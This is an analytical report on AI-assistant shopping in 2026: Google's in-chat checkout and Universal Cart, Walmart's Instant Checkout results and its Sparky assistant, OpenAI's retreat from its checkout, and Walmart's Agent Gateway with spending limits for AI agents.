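Google's checkout opened to its first shoppers on 11 February, eight days after Warren wrote to Pichai. Srinivasan (2026) announced in *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026* that people in the US could buy from Etsy and Wayfair in AI Mode and the Gemini app. Her post shows a Wayfair purchase on four phone screens: the shopper's question, a listing with a buy button, a page headed "Review your order" and another headed "Order complete".

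Google described the checkout as "rolling out", so some people had it before others. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Glenn Gabe and Brodie Clark, who both track changes to Google Search, saw it in AI Mode within a day, but its own writer couldn't find it yet. Their sightings are independent evidence that the checkout was live in AI Mode, while the evidence for the Gemini app is Google's own statement. Google did not say how many Etsy and Wayfair products had the button, or what share of its users could see it.

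### Which retailers followed by April

Srinivasan listed Shopify, Target and Walmart as "coming soon". None of them is confirmed as live in Google's checkout by the end of April.

The fact sheet from Target (2026) comes closest to confirming the launch, but the word "now" in it refers to 18 June, so the launch could have happened at any time in the four months after Google's post. HomePage News' *Target Details Third-Party AI Commerce Initiatives* adds that shoppers can use their Target accounts, promotions and Target Circle benefits there, which is more than Google's first version offered.

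On 22 March, Target changed its terms to make customers responsible for orders that an AI agent places for them, according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026). Target warns in the terms that the agent may not "act exactly as you intend in all circumstances". On 8 April, Tech Newsday still described this "Gemini-powered assistant" as upcoming, but it may have meant a separate shopping tool, so the article doesn't prove that Target's products were still missing from Google's checkout.

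Gap joined on 24 March. In a press release, Gap Inc., which also owns Old Navy, Banana Republic and Athleta, wrote that customers "will be able to" buy Gap products in AI Mode and Gemini, but gave no date (Gap Inc., 2026). Axios reported that Gap "is making" its products available there. *Gap Dives into AI Commerce with Checkout on Google Gemini* (Retail TouchPoints, 2026) reported that they "will soon be shoppable", which is closer to the release. Sven Gerjets, Gap's chief technology officer, said in an interview that the launch would come "imminently", without loyalty accounts or rewards at first.

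According to Axios, Shopify said the same day that millions of its merchants could now sell inside assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini while keeping checkout on their own sites. Shoppers leave the assistant to pay under this arrangement, so it doesn't show that Google's buy button had opened to those merchants.

| Retailer | What Google or the retailer wrote | Confirmed live in Google's checkout by the end of April? |
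|---|---|---|
| Etsy | "rolling out now" (11 February) | Yes |
| Wayfair | "rolling out now" (11 February) | Yes |
| Shopify merchants | "coming soon" (11 February) | No |
| Target | "coming soon" (11 February), "now" (18 June) | No |
| Walmart | "coming soon" (11 February) | No |
| Gap | "will be able to" (24 March) | No |

Neither Etsy nor Wayfair published sales figures from these first months. Walmart was the only large retailer to give a concrete figure, and that figure was about ChatGPT.

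### Walmart's trial of Instant Checkout

Walmart began selling through Instant Checkout in November 2025, offering about 200,000 products. That is slightly more than a typical Walmart supercenter stocks, but about 0.04% of the roughly half a billion items on Walmart's online marketplace. These comparisons are based on figures that Daniel Danker, who runs AI and product design at Walmart, gave investors on 4 March (transcript, Walmart, *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026*, 2026). Walmart hasn't said how it chose the 200,000 products.

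In an interview WIRED published on 18 March, Danker said that products sold inside ChatGPT converted at one third the rate of those that required clicking through to Walmart's website. He called the in-chat experience "unsatisfying", and Walmart was already moving away from it.

The figure is worth taking seriously, since Walmart had promoted the feature and had no obvious reason to embarrass itself. But it supports a much narrower claim than the general verdict on buying inside chatbots that many articles drew from it. Goodwin, for example, wrote in *Walmart*, a short report for Search Engine Land, that it "suggests agentic commerce isn't ready to replace traditional shopping".

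#### Different products, different shoppers

As PPC Land describes it, Danker compared two sets of products, those with a buy button in ChatGPT and those with a link. People buy some kinds of product more readily than others wherever they pay. Suppose that 6% of shoppers who look at a phone charger buy it, 1% of those who look at a television do, and the checkout makes no difference. If televisions made up a larger share of the products viewed in the in-chat group, that group would still have a lower conversion rate.

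| Invented example | Shoppers looking at chargers | Shoppers looking at televisions | Purchases | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-chat checkout | 100 | 900 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 1.5% |
| Click-out | 700 | 300 | 42 + 3 = 45 | 4.5% |

The in-chat rate is exactly one third of the click-out rate, and the whole gap comes from what people were looking at.

The product mix could instead have favoured the in-chat group. Danker told WIRED that Walmart already knew televisions were a poor fit for Instant Checkout, because a buyer would get no prompt to add an HDMI cable. If Walmart therefore favoured simple, quick purchases when it chose the 200,000 products, the checkout itself did worse than the published figure implies. Without a breakdown by product, nobody outside the two companies can tell which group the mix favoured.

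The shoppers may also have differed, since nobody assigned them to either route at random. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI's ranking took Instant Checkout into account. If this moved Walmart's in-chat offers higher, more people with only a passing interest would have seen them, and the conversion rate would have dropped even if sales rose.

#### Who was counted

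Walmart did not publish either rate, so a ratio of one to three could mean 0.5% against 1.5%, a loss of one sale per 100 shoppers, or 5% against 15%, a loss of ten. It also didn't say where it started counting, which could matter most.

Suppose again that 1,000 people see a rug with an ordinary link. Fifty click through and ten of them buy it, a conversion rate of 20%. One third of that rate, for purchases in the chat, is about 6.7%. If the in-chat rate counted everyone who saw the product, about 67 of 1,000 people would have bought the rug in the chat, more than six times as many as through the link, despite the lower conversion rate.

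This is almost certainly not what happened, because Walmart is unlikely to have dropped a checkout that sold six times as much. But it shows why a ratio of two conversion rates means little unless both rates count people from the same point. Goodwin says the higher rate applied "when users clicked through", which could mean it counted only people who had already reached Walmart's site.

A fair test would show each shopper the same products with either a button or a link, chosen at random. Walmart would then count how many people in each group bought the product from it within, say, a week, because some people see a product in ChatGPT and buy it later in the Walmart app.

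Danker was also promoting a replacement for in-chat checkout. Two weeks before the WIRED interview appeared, he had told investors that in-chat checkout was "the most rudimentary version" of shopping in ChatGPT and that Walmart's own assistant would replace it within a month. A bad result for in-chat checkout helped his case for the assistant, so even if the result was real, he may have chosen the comparison that made the point most clearly.

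The figure supports the conclusion that Walmart, which could see its own sales data, found this version of in-chat checkout disappointing enough to replace after about five months. It provides very little evidence about Etsy in Gemini, where the products, saved cards and shoppers are all different.

### What people bought, and the five boxes

Danker's explanation was that Walmart shoppers fill a cart over several days. They add peanut butter in the app one day and aluminium foil the next, then a birthday gift on the website the evening before they check out. Instant Checkout sold one item at a time, outside that cart. He said shoppers feared that "they're going to receive five boxes" when they wanted one.

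This explanation is plausible and fits what sold well, though Danker cited no survey or test for it. PPC Land reported that successful products tended to be expensive enough to avoid extra shipping charges or Walmart's fee for small orders. Someone who needs a cheap bottle of shampoo is better off adding it to the weekly shop than paying for a separate delivery. Car products, beauty, home management, hardware and tools made up more than half of Instant Checkout orders, and none of those is the usual weekly shop. By contrast, the top items in the search box of Walmart's own app are bananas, bread, milk and eggs.

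The two best-selling items in ChatGPT were vitamin and protein supplements, though other categories could still make up most of the orders. Danker linked these sales to people asking about GLP-1 drugs, which reduce appetite and which many people take to lose weight. ChatGPT might advise someone starting one of these drugs on sleep and exercise, then mention that they need more protein, and a Walmart product could come up.

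Danker was guessing at this link in the conference transcript, though PPC Land reports it as fact. He asked the audience to imagine the question behind such a purchase and said it "probably began with" someone who had just started the drugs. His guessing suggests that Walmart could see the orders but not the conversations, as retailers had feared from the start.

He called these sales "additive", meaning that Walmart would not otherwise have made them. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) credited them to Sparky, Walmart's own assistant, because Danker had said that Walmart "recently launched Sparky inside of ChatGPT". But later in the same talk he said that customers saw in-chat checkout "today" and that Sparky was still to come, and OpenAI announced the Sparky version only on 24 March. The supplement sales therefore probably came through Instant Checkout, perhaps with a few from an early test of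 Sparky.

It is harder to say whether they were extra sales, because a person who learns from ChatGPT that they need protein might have bought it at Walmart anyway on the next grocery order. Danker had better evidence on new customers. He told WIRED that ChatGPT was bringing them to Walmart at about twice the rate of search engines, partly because heavy ChatGPT users tend not to be typical Walmart customers. These new customers gave Walmart a good reason to stay in ChatGPT even as it gave up on the checkout.

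Google's buy button had the same weakness, since it sat next to a single listing. The day after the WIRED interview appeared, *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates* (Gupta, 2026) announced three optional additions to UCP. The first lets an assistant put several items from one store in a cart. The second lets it look up a store's current stock, prices and product variants, and the third lets a signed-in shopper keep member prices or free shipping. The cart would fix part of the problem, as five things from Walmart could become one order. Gupta does not mention combining them with a cart the shopper has already half filled in Walmart's app, the case Danker described. Google also promised to bring only "relevant" capabilities to AI Mode and Gemini, and gave no date.

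### OpenAI changes course

The Information reported in early March that OpenAI was scaling back Instant Checkout. OpenAI confirmed the change to Modern Retail, saying "Instant Checkout is moving to Apps". An app in ChatGPT is a program that another company builds and runs inside the chat, so the retailer would supply the checkout instead of OpenAI.

OpenAI gave its reason on 24 March. *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the first version of Instant Checkout was less flexible than the company had wanted. Merchants would use their own checkouts, and OpenAI would concentrate on helping people find products, with larger pictures, side-by-side comparisons and searches that start from a photo. OpenAI did not mention conversion rates or what would happen to the fee it had charged on each sale. In February it had begun testing advertisements, another possible source of income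 from shoppers, with a minimum commitment of $200,000 from each brand.

OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout but did not shut it down completely. Its technical documentation still listed the feature as available to approved partners, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. OpenAI also kept the Agentic Commerce Protocol but changed its main use. It had published the protocol to carry orders and payments, and now extended it to carry product listings and promotions. Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair were using it for this new purpose by 24 March.

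In a confusingly worded email on 11 March, Shopify told its merchants that buyers would soon be able to "complete purchases inside ChatGPT". Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming 'inside ChatGPT' through agentic storefronts* (2026) established that ChatGPT would show the product, but the buyer would normally pay on the merchant's own online store. The store would open in a browser window within the ChatGPT app on a phone, or in a new tab on a computer. Phone users might well feel that they had never left ChatGPT, even though the page, branding and checkout would all belong to the merchant.

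### How Sparky works inside another assistant

Walmart chose the app route. Its replacement for Instant Checkout puts Sparky inside ChatGPT, and the shopper meets two assistants in turn.

If someone asks ChatGPT how to get more protein, ChatGPT selects which retailers' products to show, if any. Walmart has no control over this selection. Danker told investors he expected Walmart to appear often because of its range, prices, delivery speed and the trust people have in it.

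If the shopper taps a protein powder from Walmart, Sparky opens within ChatGPT and handles the shopping from there. Once the shopper signs in to their Walmart account, Sparky has access to their membership status, their past purchases, including those in stores, and what is already in their cart. The powder goes into the same cart as the peanut butter and foil from earlier in the week, and Sparky may suggest something to go with it.

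The shopper can then pay through Walmart's own payment system without leaving ChatGPT. If they don't pay then, the powder will still be in their cart when they open the Walmart app the next day.

The table compares this with the checkout it replaced and with Google's native checkout.

| | Instant Checkout in ChatGPT | Sparky in ChatGPT | Google's native checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the checkout screen | OpenAI | Walmart | Google |
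| Where the card details come from | The shopper's details with OpenAI | The shopper's Walmart account | Google Pay |
| Items already in the store's cart | Left out | Included | Left out |
| Suggestions for extra items | None | From Sparky | Planned for later |

In all three, the retailer makes the sale and receives the money. They differ more in what the retailer learns and when. In Google's checkout, the retailer knows only the shopper's city, state and ZIP code until the shopper taps "Pay with GPay". With Sparky, Walmart knows who the shopper is before they decide to buy anything, and it can remember the product if they change their mind. Danker did not say whether ChatGPT would also pass on the conversation about protein.

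Sparky also protects Walmart's advertising business, which took in $6.4 billion worldwide in the 2026 financial year, 46% more than the year before. Brands pay Walmart to help sell their products, and Walmart can do that only where it chooses which products appear and in what order. Danker told investors that inside the Sparky window Walmart is "still playing exactly the same role" as in its own app. Walmart had no such window when OpenAI ran the whole purchase. With Sparky, a shopper might get a neutral recommendation from ChatGPT, tap on it, and see a list that takes advertisers into account.

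Walmart's figures also showed that orders from customers who used Sparky were about 35% larger than those from other customers, according to Axios' *Walmart extends growth streak under new CEO* (2026). This comparison has the same flaw as the conversion figure. People planning a big order have more to ask about, so the difference may be due more to who uses Sparky than to any effect it has on order size.

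It was not clear that Sparky was ready for use inside ChatGPT. Danker admitted to WIRED that it was slow, and that it gave weak answers often enough for some customers to dismiss it. Sparky also requires shoppers to sign in to Walmart before they can buy even one item, whereas Instant Checkout was meant to spare them a visit to Walmart's site. Regular customers probably won't mind, since signing in gives them their cart and membership benefits, but the new customers coming through ChatGPT had no cart or membership, and perhaps no account.

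### Did Sparky reach Gemini in April?

The ChatGPT version opened in web browsers on 24 March, with iPhone and Android to follow, and Payments Dive confirmed that Sparky powered it. Sources disagree about who could use it at first. Albu (2026) wrote in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* that paying ChatGPT subscribers had it first and that free users would follow later in the spring. PPC Land, which published before the launch, had reported that free users would have access from the start. OpenAI's announcement does not mention limiting Walmart's app to paying subscribers.

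Danker told WIRED that a similar version would come to Gemini the following month, April. No public statement from Walmart or Google confirms that it did, so any launch date is unknown, as is which Gemini users would have had access. Walmart might have missed the date, or opened Sparky to a small group without announcing it.

Google's next relevant statement, *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026), came on 20 May and listed Walmart among the retailers where shoppers could "soon" try checkout from Google's new multi-store cart. The "soon" applies to the new cart, since Wayfair is on the same list and had been selling through Google since February. The list therefore doesn't prove that shoppers couldn't yet buy from Walmart in Gemini. The post doesn't mention Sparky.

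Albu said Walmart was also discussing a version for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. If Danker's account of the plan is right, each version would work in much the same way, with small changes to Sparky's appearance to match each assistant.

### Why retailers disagreed about the checkout

In late March, Axios described retailers as split, with Gap favouring checkout inside the chat and Walmart, Sephora and Shopify's merchants keeping more control. This is right about control but doesn't make clear where people pay. Walmart customers using Sparky in ChatGPT still pay inside the chat, while customers of Shopify merchants pay on the merchant's site. Walmart and Shopify both thought the assistant's owner should not run the checkout.

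Gap was content to let Google run the checkout because it wanted to remove "friction at two critical moments", choosing the size and paying. People hesitate to buy clothes online because they don't know which size will fit, so Gap planned to add size recommendations from a company called Bold Metrics to the conversation. If Gemini has just helped someone choose a medium, sending them to another site to pay gives them time to doubt the choice. Giving up loyalty rewards at the start was a real drawback, since members might get a better deal on Gap's own site.

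When the button went live, PYMNTS's *Google Launches Agentic Commerce With Etsy and Wayfair* repeated a phrase from Wayfair's technology chief, Fiona Tan, that the company wanted to be "wherever our customers are". Those words could also have described Danker's aim for Sparky, but Wayfair and Walmart differed over how much of a retailer's own store should accompany its products on other platforms.

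Sephora took the same approach as Walmart, but more slowly. It was launching a ChatGPT app that included its loyalty programme and personal recommendations, and planned to add checkout later. Until then, customers would browse in ChatGPT and pay on Sephora's site.

What a retailer sells probably explains some of this. The five-boxes problem is serious for a shop where people buy 30 things a week. It hardly matters at Etsy, where two items from two sellers arrive in separate parcels anyway, or at Wayfair, where a rug usually comes on its own. Etsy and Wayfair, the first two retailers to go live with Google, were therefore among those with the least to lose from selling one item at a time. Gap falls in between, because people often buy a shirt and trousers together but rarely keep a cart open all week.

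Several companies treated the two assistants differently. Wayfair sold through Google's checkout but used ChatGPT only to show its products, and Target planned to do the same. They may have just accepted what Google and OpenAI each offered, since OpenAI was no longer encouraging most retailers to use its checkout and Google had just started encouraging them to use its own. Google's checkout was also free for the time being, so a retailer that tried it risked little more than the work of connecting its systems.

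## A cart for many stores and the move abroad, May to October 2026

Wayfair was also the first retailer to sell from Google's ordinary search results. On 5 May, Brodie Clark, who had spotted the checkout in AI Mode in February, found a "Buy" button in the main part of Search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands UCP Checkout To Main Search Results* (2026) confirmed it the next day with its own screenshot. The search was for "sofa bed couch", according to PPC Land's *Google brings UCP checkout out of AI Mode into main search results* (2026). Google does not allow the button on goods that need freight delivery, so this sofa bed presumably ships as a parcel.

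PPC Land reported that AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users by early 2026, but shoppers have to open it, while the main results appear after any ordinary search. Only Wayfair's unpaid listings had the button at first, and Clark expected Etsy and Target to follow. Google did not explain in its instructions to merchants how it chooses which eligible listings get a working button, or which shop comes first when several sell the same product. Clark's screenshot showed advertisements directly above the free listings, so other sellers could still pay for a place above the sofa bed.

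Whether people could buy in Gemini on a phone is less certain. A Google FAQ from September lists both the web and mobile versions of Gemini. But in August Google told developers that the checkout reached "Gemini web (app coming soon)", and in late November Google's help page still described the "Buy" button only in the web version.

### How the Universal Cart works

Google announced the Universal Cart on 19 May at I/O, its annual developer conference. Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026) promised a US launch in the summer, first in Search and Gemini and later in YouTube and Gmail. Ganapathy's *An intelligent new shopping cart* (2026) announced that the cart was available in the US on 15 October, about three weeks after the summer ended. PYMNTS's *Google Launches Intelligent Shopping Cart for Search and Gemini App* (2026) described this as the beginning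 of a rollout, so some shoppers probably had it before others. The launch did not include YouTube or Gmail, and EconoTimes' *Google Brings Universal Cart to Search and Gemini in U.S. Rollout* (2026) noted that Google gave no date for either.

The shopper starts by saving products from one or more stores, including competing ones. *Google ショッピング「Universal Cart」ついに展開【米国】* (石井, 2026) retells the launch example, in which a shopper adds a Steve Madden handbag in AI Mode, then a Quince sweater and an Ulta Beauty lip gloss in Gemini. All three are in the same cart when the shopper comes back. Google did not name Quince among the retailers that support checkout from the cart, which suggests that people can save products from more stores than they can check out from.

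Google checks items in the cart against the Shopping Graph, which has grown to more than 60 billion listings, and alerts the shopper when a price falls or a sold-out product is back in stock. This resembles the price tracking that Google launched in November 2025, except that the shopper doesn't have to set a target price. The cart does not buy anything by itself. Google said in May that it would bring AP2, its standard for purchases within limits set in advance, to its own products "in the coming months", starting with Gemini Spark.

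Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search* that the cart also adds available promo codes automatically, while EconoTimes wrote only that it shows them. Either is an improvement on Google's price-tracking checkout, which could not use promo codes.

Google built the cart on Google Wallet, so it can suggest which saved card to use based on each card's benefits. If one card gives 5% back on furniture and another gives 2% on everything, a $200 rug would earn $10 on the first and $4 on the second, and the shopper wouldn't have to look up the terms. Google's description covers perks and loyalty points but not interest, which would matter more to someone who carries a balance on the first card.

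At some stores, the shopper can pay with Google Pay in a few taps. The shopper can also click out to the retailer's own site, where the basket is already filled, and pay there.

In May, Google had also said that if someone building a computer saved incompatible parts from several retailers, the cart would warn them and suggest alternatives. The October reports by 石井, EconoTimes and Schwartz list the alerts and promo codes but do not mention this compatibility check.

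Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube* that at launch Google had not disclosed what merchants pay or how carts rank.

### One cart, several orders

A cart with products from three stores becomes three orders. Each store is the merchant of record for what it sells, sends its own confirmation, handles its own complaints and applies its own return policy.

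The transfer to a retailer's site shows why. Google's *Cart API*, a guide for merchants, describes it as "one-way": Google fills a cart on the store's system, and the store handles everything after that, including payment. The order of events is set out in Google's *购物车 API 实现*, the Chinese version of the technical instructions:

1. The shopper adds items, and Google keeps the list without contacting the store.
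2. The shopper presses a button to check out on the store's site.
3. Google sends the store a single request with the product numbers and quantities.
4. The store replies with prices and a link to a cart on its site that already holds the items.

In the guide's example, the shopper has chosen two red T-shirts at $25 each. The store returns a total of $50 and labels it an estimate because it will calculate the tax at checkout. Each request goes to one store and the link leads to that store's site, so a shopper with items from three stores has to make three transfers.

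When shoppers pay inside Google, each checkout session also belongs to one store, and that store's payment processor charges the card, so they should expect a separate charge from each seller. Google's documents do not describe a single payment for everything, although Schwartz's statement that people could "check out in a single" Universal Cart sounds like one. Google could in principle let shoppers place several orders with one button, but the stores would still process them separately.

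This can cost the shopper money. Suppose two stores each deliver free on orders over $35, and the cart holds a $25 item from each. Neither order qualifies, so the shopper pays for delivery twice. A single store with the same minimum would have delivered both items free.

Google lists purchases made through Gemini together on its "My orders" page, which shows each order's status, total, seller and payment method. Google keeps this information indefinitely unless the shopper asks Google to delete it. Deleting an order from the page does not cancel it.

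A retailer also cannot see that a shopper has added its rug to the Universal Cart until the shopper presses the transfer button or starts a checkout, so it cannot send a reminder before then. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) argued that this changes how advertisers can pursue shoppers who abandon a cart. Google can still send an alert about the rug, but the alert returns the shopper to a cart that may also hold a rival's rug.

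### What the cart does for single-item checkout

Walmart's Daniel Danker objected in his "five boxes" complaint that Instant Checkout sold one item at a time and ignored the cart that Walmart's customers were already filling.

The transfer solves the first part. Someone who saves peanut butter, foil and shampoo from Walmart can send all three to Walmart's site together and place one order. The transfer uses the single-store cart that Gupta announced in March.

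It is less clear whether a shopper can pay for those three items together inside Google. The message format allows orders with more than one item, since the sample order in Google's checkout guide contains running shoes and a T-shirt. But in September, a month before the Universal Cart launched, Google's developer FAQ still listed multi-item carts as "upcoming". It is unclear from the launch reports whether this had changed by October. If it had not, people who pay with Google Pay may still have to buy the products in their cart one at a time.

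The second part of the complaint mostly remains. Google's instructions have the store create a new cart for the transferred items and do not require it to add them to an existing one. A retailer could combine the two carts once the customer signs in, and Walmart has good reason to do so. Walmart's own assistant, Sparky, avoids the problem by using the customer's Walmart cart from the start.

Google's cart lets people shop the way Danker described, adding one thing on Monday and another on Thursday, but in Google's cart instead of Walmart's. Someone who uses both will have items split between them, and Google's instructions don't describe a way to move items from Walmart's cart back to Google's.

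Membership benefits were also incomplete. In early December, Google's merchant guide still marked account linking as "coming soon" for stores joining its checkout, although some participating stores already offered it. A Walmart+ member might therefore get free delivery after moving the items to Walmart's site but not when paying inside Google, unless Walmart had a separate arrangement.

### Which retailers take payment inside Google

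Google said that Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart, Wayfair and many Shopify merchants support checkout from the cart. In May it had named Fenty and Steve Madden as examples of the Shopify merchants. It has not published a list of which stores take Google Pay in the cart and which accept only a transfer. 石井 lists all of these retailers under direct purchase from the cart, but the same passage covers both ways to pay.

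A retailer can offer either method or both, so its name on the list does not show which it offers. The table lists the other evidence.

| Retailer | Named at the cart's launch | Separate evidence of payment inside Google |
|---|---|---|
| Wayfair | Yes | Live since February |
| Ulta Beauty | Yes | In AI Mode from about 23 April, according to PPC Land |
| Target | Yes | Its June fact sheet says shoppers can "now" buy in Search and Gemini |
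| Walmart | Yes | None |
| Nike and Sephora | Yes | None |
| Shopify merchants | Yes, as a group | None that covers the whole group |
| Etsy | No | Live since February |

The evidence is strongest for Wayfair, because outsiders saw its button working in both AI Mode and the main results. Google presented the names as examples, so Etsy's absence from the list does not mean that it had left Google's checkout. Gap, which announced in March that it would join, was not named either.

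Walmart's position is the least clear. By October, Google was naming it as part of a launched product instead of a planned one, which was progress since February. But a shopper who puts a Walmart tent in the cart may still pay on Walmart's website. That would fit the company's wish in January to keep purchases within "familiar" Walmart surroundings, and it would preserve the customer's membership and saved cards. However, it would not be the in-chat purchase that most people understood from the January headlines.

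The transfer is also much easier for a retailer to set up. Google offers it as a "fast-track" option, without the full product data, safety warnings or customer-support details that Google's own checkout requires. The retailer only has to build and test a connection for receiving carts. To take payment inside Google, it must also build the checkout itself, send order updates and agree to the UCP Program Addendum. According to the guide for the transfer, retailers can also suggest extra products once the shopper reaches their site, a chance they lose when Google runs the checkout. More retailers will probably choose the transfer for these reasons. If they do, the number of stores in the cart will be a poor measure of how many sell inside Google.

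### Amazon and the council

Amazon was not among the retailers in the cart, although it had joined the Tech Council that guides UCP, the standard behind the cart. It became a member on 24 April, along with Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe, according to PPC Land. Amazon's membership was surprising because it had blocked other companies' AI bots from its site and was building its own shopping agents.

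Google described its new partners as helping to "steer this open standard", which gives them influence over the rules by which assistants and stores exchange data. Neither Google nor PPC Land mentioned any requirement to list products in Gemini, accept Google Pay or even use UCP, and companies that do adopt UCP can choose which parts to support. Salesforce and Stripe had already made a firmer commitment in March, when Gupta wrote that they would build UCP into their platforms. Amazon may just want a say in a standard that its competitors are adopting.

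### PayPal, Affirm and Klarna

In January, Google promised that shoppers would "soon" be able to use PayPal in its checkout. Neither company appears to have announced that they now can. In May, Google's help page for merchants said only that more forms of payment "may become available in the future". Google's instructions for shoppers, as of 25 November, describe one way to pay, a button marked "Pay with GPay", and do not mention PayPal.

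Google also told merchants in its September FAQ that its AI products support only one kind of Google Pay credential, the ordinary card number. A store can list others in its settings, but the checkout ignores them. None of this rules out a small private test of PayPal, but a shopper could not have counted on using it by December.

Meanwhile, on 22 September, PayPal announced a partnership with Meta that would let people buy from PayPal merchants worldwide through Meta's Muse assistant (PYMNTS, *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout*, 2026). PayPal was willing to work inside an AI assistant, so the delay at Google must have another cause, which neither company has explained.

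On 20 May, Google said that it would add Affirm and Klarna, which let people buy now and pay later, usually in instalments, to Google Pay. This would matter most for expensive goods such as furniture, where a shopper might prefer four payments of $200 to one of $800. Google announced the options as part of its plans for UCP purchases but did not give a start date. The reports on the October launch and Google's November help page for Gemini do not mention either company, so it is unconfirmed whether shoppers can use them in the checkout.

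### Australia, India, Canada and the UK

The January announcement had promised expansion abroad "in the coming months" without naming a country. In May, Google said its checkout would reach Canada and Australia in the coming months, and the UK later.

On 1 December, *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that people in Australia and India could now buy in AI Mode. This was the first confirmed expansion, and one of the two countries had not been in the plan.

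| Country | Google's plan in May | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | "In the coming months" | Checkout available in AI Mode |
| India | Not mentioned | Checkout available in AI Mode |
| Canada | "In the coming months" | No confirmed launch |
| UK | "Later" | No confirmed launch |

Google's own pages are inconsistent about how far the checkout had progressed in Australia and Canada. By May, the merchant help page said that it applied to products in the US, Canada and Australia, which could suggest that the checkout was open in all three, but it also said that people "may see this checkout experience soon". In June, Google's *How to onboard to the Universal Commerce Protocol in Merchant Center* still limited the checkout to "select US merchants".

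On 4 December, three days after Schwartz's report, Google wrote that its tool for connecting stores would reach Australia and Canada "early next year". This is consistent with the Australian launch, because Google could have connected a few Australian retailers through an early-access programme before opening the tool to everyone, as it had with its first American retailers. The timing suggests that the choice of stores in Australia was still small.

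Shoppers may also wrongly assume they can buy through Gemini wherever it helps them shop. Google lists 21 countries and regions where Gemini can find and compare products, including Canada, Japan and Brazil, but the list does not show where the "Buy" button works. Google has launched the Universal Cart only in the US.

### The European Union and the July fine

Google's expansion plans do not mention the European Union. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Google launches Universal Cart in the US, with checkout built into Search* that Europe's absence was "not an oversight", and linked it to a fine the European Commission had imposed three months before the cart's launch.

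The Commission issued the €890 million fine under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets rules for the largest online platforms. Of this, €460 million was for self-preferencing, or favouring Google's own services over competing ones. According to Constantin, this part of the decision covered search results for shopping, hotels, transport and sports. The Commission gave Google 60 days to stop, after which it could impose daily penalties linked to the worldwide turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Constantin, a critic, wrote that Google's answer was to "make search worse".

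The fine was for how Google presented its services in search results. According to Constantin, the decision does not forbid a shopping cart or a checkout. Constantin infers the link to the Universal Cart from the cart's place inside Google's own results. Google has not publicly said why it left the EU out.

The inference is reasonable. A cart that appears in Search and keeps people there until they pay gives a Google service a prominent position that no competitor can match. A price-comparison site that wanted to offer its own cart could fairly complain. Google had just received a large fine and a deadline, so it would have had an obvious reason to avoid a new dispute with the same regulator.

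But the July fine cannot explain why Google left the EU out of its original plan. Google named Canada, Australia and the UK in May, two months before the fine. It may have expected trouble, since the Commission investigates a company before fining it, but in that case the law and the investigation explain the omission more than the fine does.

Constantin also described the cart as holding products from "rival retailers", and called this the kind of placement that Brussels had punished. Those retailers compete with one another, as Wayfair and Target do in selling rugs, but Google sells no rugs and is not the merchant of record for any order in the cart. The legal question would be whether Google favors its cart over other companies' shopping services, which the reported findings do not establish.

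Gemini's list of shopping countries includes no EU country, even for comparing products without buying them, which suggests that the cause of the EU's absence may go beyond checkout. The UK is also missing from the list, yet Google plans to bring its checkout there, so a country's absence does not show that Google has decided to stay away. European retailers can still adopt UCP, since it is an open standard, and connect their stores to any other assistant that uses it.

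## Walmart's rules for AI agents and the sales figures of late 2026

On 21 October 2026, six days after Google's Universal Cart opened to US shoppers, Walmart announced the Walmart Agent Gateway in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). The Gateway is a direct connection through which approved AI agents can search for products and place orders. Walmart also introduced a set of terms for agents, along with Agent Profiles, which let customers control what each agent may spend.

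An agent here is software that carries out several steps by itself, such as finding a product, comparing prices and paying. Meta's Muse, launched in September, is an example. *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Sensor Tower, a market research company, put Muse's downloads at more than 10 million. That figure doesn't measure how many people bought anything with Muse.

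Agents could already shop at Walmart by signing in with the customer's login and clicking through the website. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) describes two problems Walmart saw with this. The order history does not separate the customer's purchases from the agent's. The website is also designed for people, so agents are slow, make mistakes and sometimes get stuck.

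### How an agent buys from Walmart

If a shopper asks Muse to order the usual bread and milk, Muse sends the request through the gateway, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside services. The first time Muse shops this way, Walmart creates a profile for it, and the shopper links the profile by signing in to Walmart.

By default, the shopper has to approve every order. Shoppers can instead set a spending limit, and Walmart gave $50, $100 and $200 as examples. Muse's purchases appear separately from the shopper's own, and the shopper can cut off its access at any time. Walmart compared this to adding a cardholder to a credit card, although the agent never sees the card number and cannot change the payment method. The tools are for all Walmart account holders, including those who don't pay for Walmart+, according to KSL's *Walmart launches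 tools for AI agents to shop for customers*.

Rijo pointed out that Walmart did not say whether a spending limit applies to each order, each day or each month. If a $100 limit applies to each order, an agent could place three $90 orders in an afternoon and spend $270. If it applies to each month, the agent could place only one of those orders that month. Either way, the agent could still buy the wrong item, such as the wrong milk, if the price were within the limit. Walmart may also ask customers to confirm orders within the limit, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026).

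Under Walmart's terms, agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends", as Sunil (2026) reported in *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*. Agents may use only the information they need for the task, and Walmart will block those that break the rules. Walmart can't easily check intent, because the shopper states it to Muse and Walmart receives only the resulting request. The approval step is therefore probably a better safeguard than the rule on intent.

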